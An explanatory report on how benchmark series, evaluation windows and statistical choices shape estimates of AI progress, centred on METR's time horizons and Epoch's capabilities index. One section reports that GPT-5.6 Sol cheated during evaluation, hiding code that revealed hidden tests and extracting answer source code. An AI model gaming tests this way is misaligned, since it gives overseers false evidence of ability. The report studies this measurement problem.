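# Choosing benchmark series and evaluation windows to measure progress in AI capability and safety

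## Benchmarks, series, windows and trends

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mostly by giving successive models the same tests and comparing the scores by date. The resulting estimates of how fast AI systems are becoming more capable, or safer, can differ widely even when they come from one source. In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update of its figures on the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. One table in it gives doubling times for that length of 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. All three figures use the same method, although the first includes older estimates for models from before 2023. Over a year, the slowest of these rates multiplies task length by 3.6 and the fastest by 17.

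### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model completes. A model's harness is the software, tools, prompts and budget it runs with, and changing the harness can change the score. When METR moved from its in-house evaluation software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. Its estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes under the old harness and 78 under the new one.

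Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Second Thoughts' 2025 blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that someone then builds a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the two cannot form one long record. METR gets round this by rating every task by how long a skilled person needs for it, which puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This scale has a ceiling too, as METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*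 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

A series consists of the scores on one measure for successive models, ordered by date. Frontier models are those among the most capable at their date, and a frontier series keeps only the models that set a new record. If four successive releases score 30, 42, 38 and 45, the frontier series drops the 38. This matters because developers release many small, cheap models, which lower the average but don't show the best that AI can do. However, a frontier series depends on somebody having tested the record-setters. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon. If an untested model was the first to reach some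 level, that level will appear in the series only with a later release.

The window is the span of dates from which an analyst estimates a trend, and the trend is the line that best fits the series within it. On an index the slope of the line is a number of points per year. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as the time horizon, the analyst fits the line to the logarithm and usually reports the doubling time, d, in days. The growth over one year then follows from

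yearly growth factor = 2^(365/d)

which for METR's three doubling times gives 3.6, 6.9 and 17. The formula is more sensitive the shorter the doubling time. Ten days off the 196 would raise yearly growth from 3.6 to 3.9, whereas ten days off the 89 would raise it from 17 to 25. Even rounding leaves a trace: *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts METR's older "7 months" into growth of about 3.3 times a year, a little below what the unrounded 196 days imply.

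All of this assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may show only which of two models is better, not by how much, in which case they can't be used to measure the speed of progress. Human working time is arguably a better scale than percentages, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it is uneven too. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If models moved through the 2-to-30-minute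 range during an evaluation window, the measured doubling time would be short even though the improvement was modest.

### Noise in a single score

A model that scores 80% on one set of tasks would probably score a little more or less on another set of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the model's true average over that pool. For tasks that a model either passes or fails,

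standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks this is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If the errors of the two runs are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, and the standard error of the difference between two scores near 80% is 2.5 points. A gap of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

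Comparing two models task by task reduces the error in the difference between their scores. If each model passes 80% of the same 500 tasks and their successes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 160 tasks, with one passing where the other fails. But models of similar accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Tasks that both models pass or both fail contribute nothing to the difference between their scores. If the models disagree on only 80 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. This matches Wang's rule of thumb that the error of a paired difference is about as large as the error of one score. When METR changed its harness, the confidence intervals for o3 overlapped almost entirely (49 to 171 minutes under the old harness,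 39 to 150 under the new), but a paired test across tasks found a statistically significant drop.

Averaging a model's repeated answers to each question also helps, but only up to a point. Wang distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions in the benchmark. Averaging reduces only the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance when the analyst neither pairs nor averages, and 2 to 4 points when the analyst does both.

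The simple formula can also greatly understate the standard error, because it counts every question as a separate piece of evidence. In reading tests, several questions often concern one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. For one such test, Miller found a standard error three times the naive figure once he allowed for the grouping. The same problem arises in tests of how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) poses each question in several paraphrases, so it resamples whole questions when it estimates the error. Grading by AI adds another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) included the variation from the choice of judging model and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology,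 the naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, which were therefore two to three times as large.

### Noise in a trend

A larger benchmark makes each score more exact, but it does not make models arrive on schedule. Some releases land above the trend and others below it, for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of tasks. This scatter limits how well a short series can reveal a rate. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the textbook formula is

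standard error of the slope = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, t the date of each model, t̄ the average date, and the sum runs over all models in the window.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A capabilities index gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from many benchmarks. In this example, a new record appears on the index every two months, the true rate of progress is 15 points a year, and the records scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. A six-month window then contains four records, at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from the average date. The squares of these distances add up to 20, so the standard error of the fitted slope is 2/√20, or 0.45 points a month, which is 5.4 points a year.

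| Window | Records | Standard error of the slope (points a year) | 95% range of estimates (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 4.5 to 25.5 |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.3 | 10.6 to 19.4 |
| 24 months | 13 | 0.9 | 13.3 to 16.7 |

With half a year of data, an analyst who makes no mistakes could still report progress at a third of its true rate or at well over one and a half times that rate. The table somewhat understates the uncertainty, because it treats the scatter as known beforehand. An analyst who has to estimate the scatter from the same four records must use a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96, and an estimate of 15 would then be compatible with no progress. A longer window reduces the error because it adds records and spreads them further apart. In this example, each doubling of the window cuts the error by a factor of about two and a half.

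The formula assumes that the errors of different records are independent, but in AI data they seldom are. Successive models from one developer often share training data and methods, so if one model does unusually well on some kind of task, its successor may too. If the errors of neighbouring records in the example had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation faded with distance along the series, the standard error over 24 months would be 1.3 points a year instead of 0.9.

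All the models in a series also face the same tasks, and how an error in those tasks affects the trend depends on the kind of error. An error that moves every model up or down by the same proportion changes the level of the trend but not its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, tested this for errors in the human working times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test one bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, which would change the slope of the trend because mainly the recent models reach those tasks.

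### The cost of a long window

The formula assumes a single rate of progress throughout the window, and under that assumption the longest available window is always best. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a clear acceleration in several measures around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If that is right, a line fitted from 2019 onwards averages over two periods with different rates.

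If progress on the invented index runs at 8 points a year for twelve months and then at 16 for the next twelve, a line fitted through all 24 months has an expected slope of 12, a rate that held in neither year. Its standard error is only about one point, and the bend is easy to overlook because it raises the scatter around the line only from 2 points to about 2.4. Using the last twelve months alone gives a larger standard error, 2.3 points, but an expected slope of 16, which is the current rate. On these assumptions, the two windows estimate the current rate equally well when the rate has changed by about 4 points a year, and the longer window is better for smaller changes. This threshold is hard to apply because the analyst is trying to find out how large the change was.

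*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, revisits an earlier forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the median forecast was 24 because recent doublings looked faster. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous record-holder. At a doubling time of 196 days, that increase should have taken about eight months. One release is weak evidence, and the post does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR's original report had already contained a hint of the faster pace, but it rested on six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Readers had a good statistical reason to discount it as noise, but those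 who did were left with a trend that was too slow.

Any stated rate of progress depends on the dates, the measure, the models and who does the measuring. Anthropic and METR both estimated how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025; Anthropic's figure was 1.7 times and METR's was 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the figures differed because it had included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. As an outside measurer, METR could include them only because Anthropic gave it access, on terms Anthropic set. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

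## METR's time horizon and its three doubling times

METR calculated its three doubling times from the same series of models, using a different starting date for each. The latest starting date gives the shortest doubling time, which is also the most sensitive to METR's other choices, such as which tasks to include and how to score a model that cheats.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the task and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no successful human attempt,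 a researcher estimates the length.

METR doesn't count failed human attempts, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that taking these failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

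p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t the length of the task in human time. The other two numbers, h and β, differ from model to model, and the software picks the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the second figure that METR publishes:

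80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. That implies a very flat curve, with a β of about 0.6. The model would pass 87% of half-hour tasks and 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 did 5 percentage points better on 12-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would rise to about 17 hours.

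Both published horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. One of the original study's main authors explained in a note for METR that a model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens.

METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks. To compute error bars, METR randomly resamples families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. The resulting intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

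The last step is the trend line through the logarithms of the record horizons. The doubling time is log 2 divided by its slope.

METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and passed the rest some of the time. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model passes half its attempts at every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours.

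### One record, three starting dates

The January 2026 update lets readers compare both the windows and the task sets. The last column below starts from METR's 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and projects it one year ahead at each of the new rates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite of 170 tasks (days) | Doubling time, new suite of 228 tasks (days) | Projected horizon in November 2026 (hours) |
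|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 19 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 37 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 92 |

The choice of starting date alone changes the one-year projection nearly fivefold. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For the window from 2023, METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, so the projected 37 hours could be anywhere from 26 to 57. It gave no interval for the window from 2024.

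Later models allow a partial test of the three rates, which predicted horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for the release date of Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was 12 hours, above all three predictions, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set the next record. *The Task Horizon*, a chart Poleg built from METR's results file, places the latest observation in April 2026. The predictions for that month were about 9, 11 and 15 hours, and METR put the model at 16 hours or more, the ceiling of its scale.

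Both results favour the fastest rate, or an even faster one. They are weaker evidence than two separate confirmations, because both models come from one developer and both are at the limit of what the tasks can measure. An indirect estimate from late 2026 is lower. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, converted scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Naam's critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports this figure, which is close to the projection from the 2023 window.

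In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Five months later, METR's fit to results on the old suite from 2024 onwards gave 109 days, which is shorter than his estimate for either year. New record-setting models such as Opus 4.5 probably explain part of the gap, and the choice of models at the start of each window may explain some of the rest.

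Reports that repeat these figures tend to omit the window they cover. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) said the doubling time in METR's original chart was four months. The original figure, from March 2025, was seven months. Four months is close to the newer rates, whose windows start in 2023 or 2024.

### How the new tasks changed the rate

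The full-series doubling time is 196 days under both suites, partly because both trend lines start from the same earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Running these models on the new tasks would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Only the two shorter windows show the effect of the new tasks, which make progress look faster in both.

METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, often because the instructions were confusing or because a model could pass without doing the work. Several time horizon estimates changed substantially. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%.

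Between that version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. GPT-4's lower score on the new suite accounts for 1.2 of the additional 1.4 doublings. This is a rough calculation from the two ends of the period, and a line through all the models also reflects GPT-5's higher score. Still, much of the faster growth on the new suite seems to come from a lower starting point. The window from 2024 excludes that version of GPT-4, but the measured horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, also fell, from about 9 minutes to 5.

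METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It still considers the new suite an improvement. It notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but concedes that this is not very reassuring. The interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

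The set of models changed as well as the tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and the rest had been so far behind the frontier at release that they would hardly have affected the trend. The two columns of the table therefore cover overlapping but different groups of models.

The new suite is least certain for its longest tasks. It has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, which considerably narrowed the error bars for recent models. But METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14, and the other 26 times are estimates.

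Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes, so the horizon doubled every 113 days. If the longer tasks were a third shorter than METR believes, and the horizon of Opus 4.5 shrank in proportion, the doubling time would be 149 days. An error of that size is plausible, since METR itself found that it takes a range of a factor of four in either direction to capture 80% of its researchers' estimates.

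The author's note for METR answers this worry for the long-run trend. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length cannot change the doubling time much. The slope is also about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This argument supports the 196-day doubling time well, but the 89-day one much less. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and removing one lengthens the doubling time by 8%. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 there are only about six doublings, so removing one lengthens the doubling time by 20%.

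### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, β. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are meant to keep a curve from fitting noise, but this one made every curve too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve through their results crosses 50% at a longer task length, which made their horizons too long. Weak models' horizons came out too short.

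The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but its effect on the trend was much smaller. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. Because there have been six to eight doublings since early 2024, losing a third of one would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only four or five days.

Later that month, a METR researcher examined other reasonable choices in a post. The researcher focused on Opus 4.6 because it had the longest horizon, and so the fewest tasks hard enough to help estimate its curve.

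| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 hours |
| Same curve, with a pass on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and adjustment for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because giving the model a better record shortens its horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few, the fit has to flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Changing those failures to passes lets the curve steepen again. Among the alternatives the researcher tried, a logistic curve with the same steepness for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

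The researcher adjusted for errors because the longest estimates in a noisy list of task lengths are more likely to be too high than too low. To gauge the effect, the researcher added more random error to the task lengths, watched how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a list without error. This procedure is shaky, because adding about as much noise as the data already contains sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

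The result for private tasks depends on very few problems. METR has published about 15% of the suite, including five AI research problems from a collection called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 scored between 86 and 100% on four of these, compared with between 0 and 50% for Opus 4.5. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon is 40% shorter. Memorisation could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The researcher concluded that a handful of tasks can change a result this much even when nothing has gone wrong.

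Most of these changes lower the estimates for recent models more than for older ones, so they would also slow the measured trend somewhat. None of them moves the Opus 4.6 estimate outside its published interval, but that interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The researcher considered task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of the modelling choices.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

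In June 2026, a different choice mattered more than any of these. METR (2026) began testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite before OpenAI released the model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

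METR then had to decide how to treat attempts in which the model cheated. Such an attempt doesn't show that the model can do the task, which is a reason to score it as a failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if it had needed to, so scoring the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts.

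Opus 4.5 and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol are seven months apart. If the time horizon rose from 320 minutes to 11.3 hours in that time, it doubled every 197 days, almost exactly the long-run trend since 2019. If it rose to 71 hours, the doubling time is 57 days, and if it rose to more than 270 hours, the doubling time is under 38 days. The acceleration seems to have ended if the first value is used and to have become much stronger if the second is used, although only the scoring differs between them.

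METR could count every cheat as a failure for all models, but that wouldn't make the series consistent. A developer could train its next model to cheat less and produce a jump in the measured horizon with no gain in ability. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Outsiders are further limited in what they can check because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's report.

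METR's next evaluations relied less on a single number. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. It combined the results with other evidence to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. This approach may well be more useful for that question, but it doesn't add a data point to the time-horizon trend.

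### Few tasks and many possible curves

Critics had pointed out the shortage of tasks before models outgrew the suite. Shashwat Goel noted that it contained only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 had their horizons, so passing one more task raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. In his note for METR, the author largely accepts the point. He writes that the original study preferred quality to quantity, and that its size was adequate at first but was becoming a problem as models outgrew the shorter tasks. He has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees no sense in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20% above the last record, but he defends the slope of the long-run trend. Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, which supports Goel's criticism, at least for individual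 models.

Another objection is that the same data may fit several curves that predict different futures. A February 2026 paper fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially at first and then levels off, and predicted a plateau. METR had considered such curves and rejected them because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when an S-curve is fitted to its early part alone, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

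Both sides have a point, because the early part of a sigmoid is nearly identical to an exponential. When the horizon has reached a tenth of its eventual ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below its initial exponential. At half the ceiling, where growth begins to slow in absolute terms, it is below by a factor of two, which is about the usual error of a single METR estimate. An analyst looking at the latest model could therefore miss the turning point, and METR's observation that growth had not slowed doesn't exclude a plateau a few doublings away.

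An early plateau is easier to test. If growth had already passed the midpoint of a sigmoid when Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours, the ceiling would have to be below 10.7 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the same month as the paper, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in the spring. The Opus 4.6 result is inconclusive alone because its interval is wide, but the two results together are fairly strong evidence against a ceiling that low. GPT-5.6 Sol could still make an early plateau plausible to anyone who accepts only the 11.3-hour figure, since a later model would then have a shorter horizon.

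A higher ceiling remains possible, but the old suite can't show whether one exists. It has no task longer than 30 hours, so the results would bunch near the top whether or not the models had stopped improving. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a milder slowdown, with growth returning to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expects this to happen once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest of the budget.

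### From benchmark tasks to real work

Many readers care less about the exact rate than about what the chart implies for jobs and AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it widely, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. METR's author rejects that reading. METR had applied the same method in other fields and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Even within software, the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work.

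Naam estimates the size of the difference. OpenAI and Google have published AI success rates, by task length, on tasks that their own staff assign. From these he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's contractors start without any knowledge of the project, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the METR-based estimates three or four times as long.

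His second claim, that the horizon on real tasks also grows far more slowly, would matter more for the doubling times, but the evidence for it is weaker. It compares June with October at one company, which is a very short window for measuring a trend. OpenAI also revised its method between its two reports, though the later one covers a longer period. If the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is constant, METR's rates still hold, but if it is growing, the 89-day doubling time describes progress on tasks that are unusually easy for AI developers to train for. The author acknowledges this risk in the note for METR, since any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training.

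In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next revision, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, which is further evidence against an early plateau. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments. The January revision had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though its tasks were much like the earlier ones. The new revision changes the tasks far more, so growth rates on the new and old tasks can be compared only where METR has run the same models on both.

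## Epoch's capabilities index and the turning point of 2024

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, covers more subjects than METR's series and doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. It combines the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks, using models tested on several benchmarks to put all the scores on one scale. Like METR's series, it seems to show that progress sped up in 2024. The evidence for a change is fairly good, but the date and cause of the change are much less certain.

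### How the index joins benchmarks

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work. The paper uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. To bridge the gaps, it assumes that each model has a single ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

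expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a sigmoid, like METR's logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. Going from 20% to 80% takes an increase in ability of 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and 35 points on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08.

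The method only works if the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose one group of models took only benchmark A and another took only benchmark B. Since the formula contains only the difference between C and D, an analyst could add 20 points to every C and D in the second group and predict exactly the same scores, so there would be no way to tell from the data which group was stronger. A single model that took both benchmarks removes the ambiguity. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and this model scores 80% on A and 20% on B, then B is about 28 points harder. But with only one shared model, an error in its scores moves the whole group. The index therefore includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores nearer 0% or 100% carry little information about how far a model is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

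Overlap still does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the 20-point gap is a convention, a rate of 15 points a year is meaningless on its own, but the ratio of two rates is meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. On that basis, 8 points a year implies a doubling time of about 230 days, and 15 points a year implies about 120 days.

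Epoch refits all the scores together when new results arrive, so existing scores can change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data but is slightly behind it in the September 2026 data. Since the paper, Epoch has also changed its statistical method from least squares to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model.

The estimated rate of progress depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the statistical model 100 times, the estimate usually stayed within about a fifth of its central value. Reducing an AI model to one number also hides some specialisation. Claude models do better than expected from their general ability on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that requires them to identify where photographs were taken.

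### The break of April 2024

The published index leaves out models from before 2023 because few scores exist for them. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, called this a mistake because older, saturated benchmarks would show whether the method can extend a series across generations of tests. When Epoch AI looked for a change in trend, it moved the cutoff back to December 2021. That gave it 149 models over four years, and 17 of those models set a record.

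The analysts fitted two straight lines to these 17 records, requiring them to meet at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. To measure the uncertainty, they resampled the data many times and refitted the lines. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration in METR's series, of 40% in October 2024.

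Only six records come before the break, so the slower rate depends on these few models:

| Record-setting model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 104.0 |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 109.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | 110.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.6 |

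The index rose by almost 15 points in the first three months, by 7 in the following year, and by less than 1 in the year after GPT-4. The rate of 8.3 points a year is an average over these three very different periods. If the window began with GPT-4, the frontier would hardly move before the break, so the speed-up would appear much larger. Epoch says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. This is plausible for the existence of a break but less plausible for its size. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year of progress at the faster rate.

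One of the later records appears to have the wrong date. The data list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. Epoch's newer data separate two versions of that model, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. The earlier analysis seems to have paired the September version's score with the May version's date, which would have shifted the estimated break earlier.

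In a later analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the same index by type of model instead of by date. Scores rise by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year across the 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the other one. A trend fitted with two connected lines can't reproduce such a jump, so part of the jump shows up as a steeper slope, which may start too early. That could be another reason the estimated break comes five months before the first reasoning models.

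Although the split suggests that reasoning made the difference, something else seems to have contributed to the faster progress of 2024, because models without reasoning also sped up. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 hides this change. However, 11 points a year probably overstates the underlying rate, because Claude 3 Opus was chosen as the starting point after looking at the data and comes at the end of a flat stretch.

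### Testing a break that the data suggested

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the break is evidence of a real change only if it improves the fit by more than chance would. Epoch compared the two lines using AIC and BIC, standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The broken line did better on both, though less clearly on BIC. The improvement in fit is smaller than the change from 8 to 15 points suggests. Epoch's figures imply that a single straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation in the 17 records, compared with 96.5% for the broken line.

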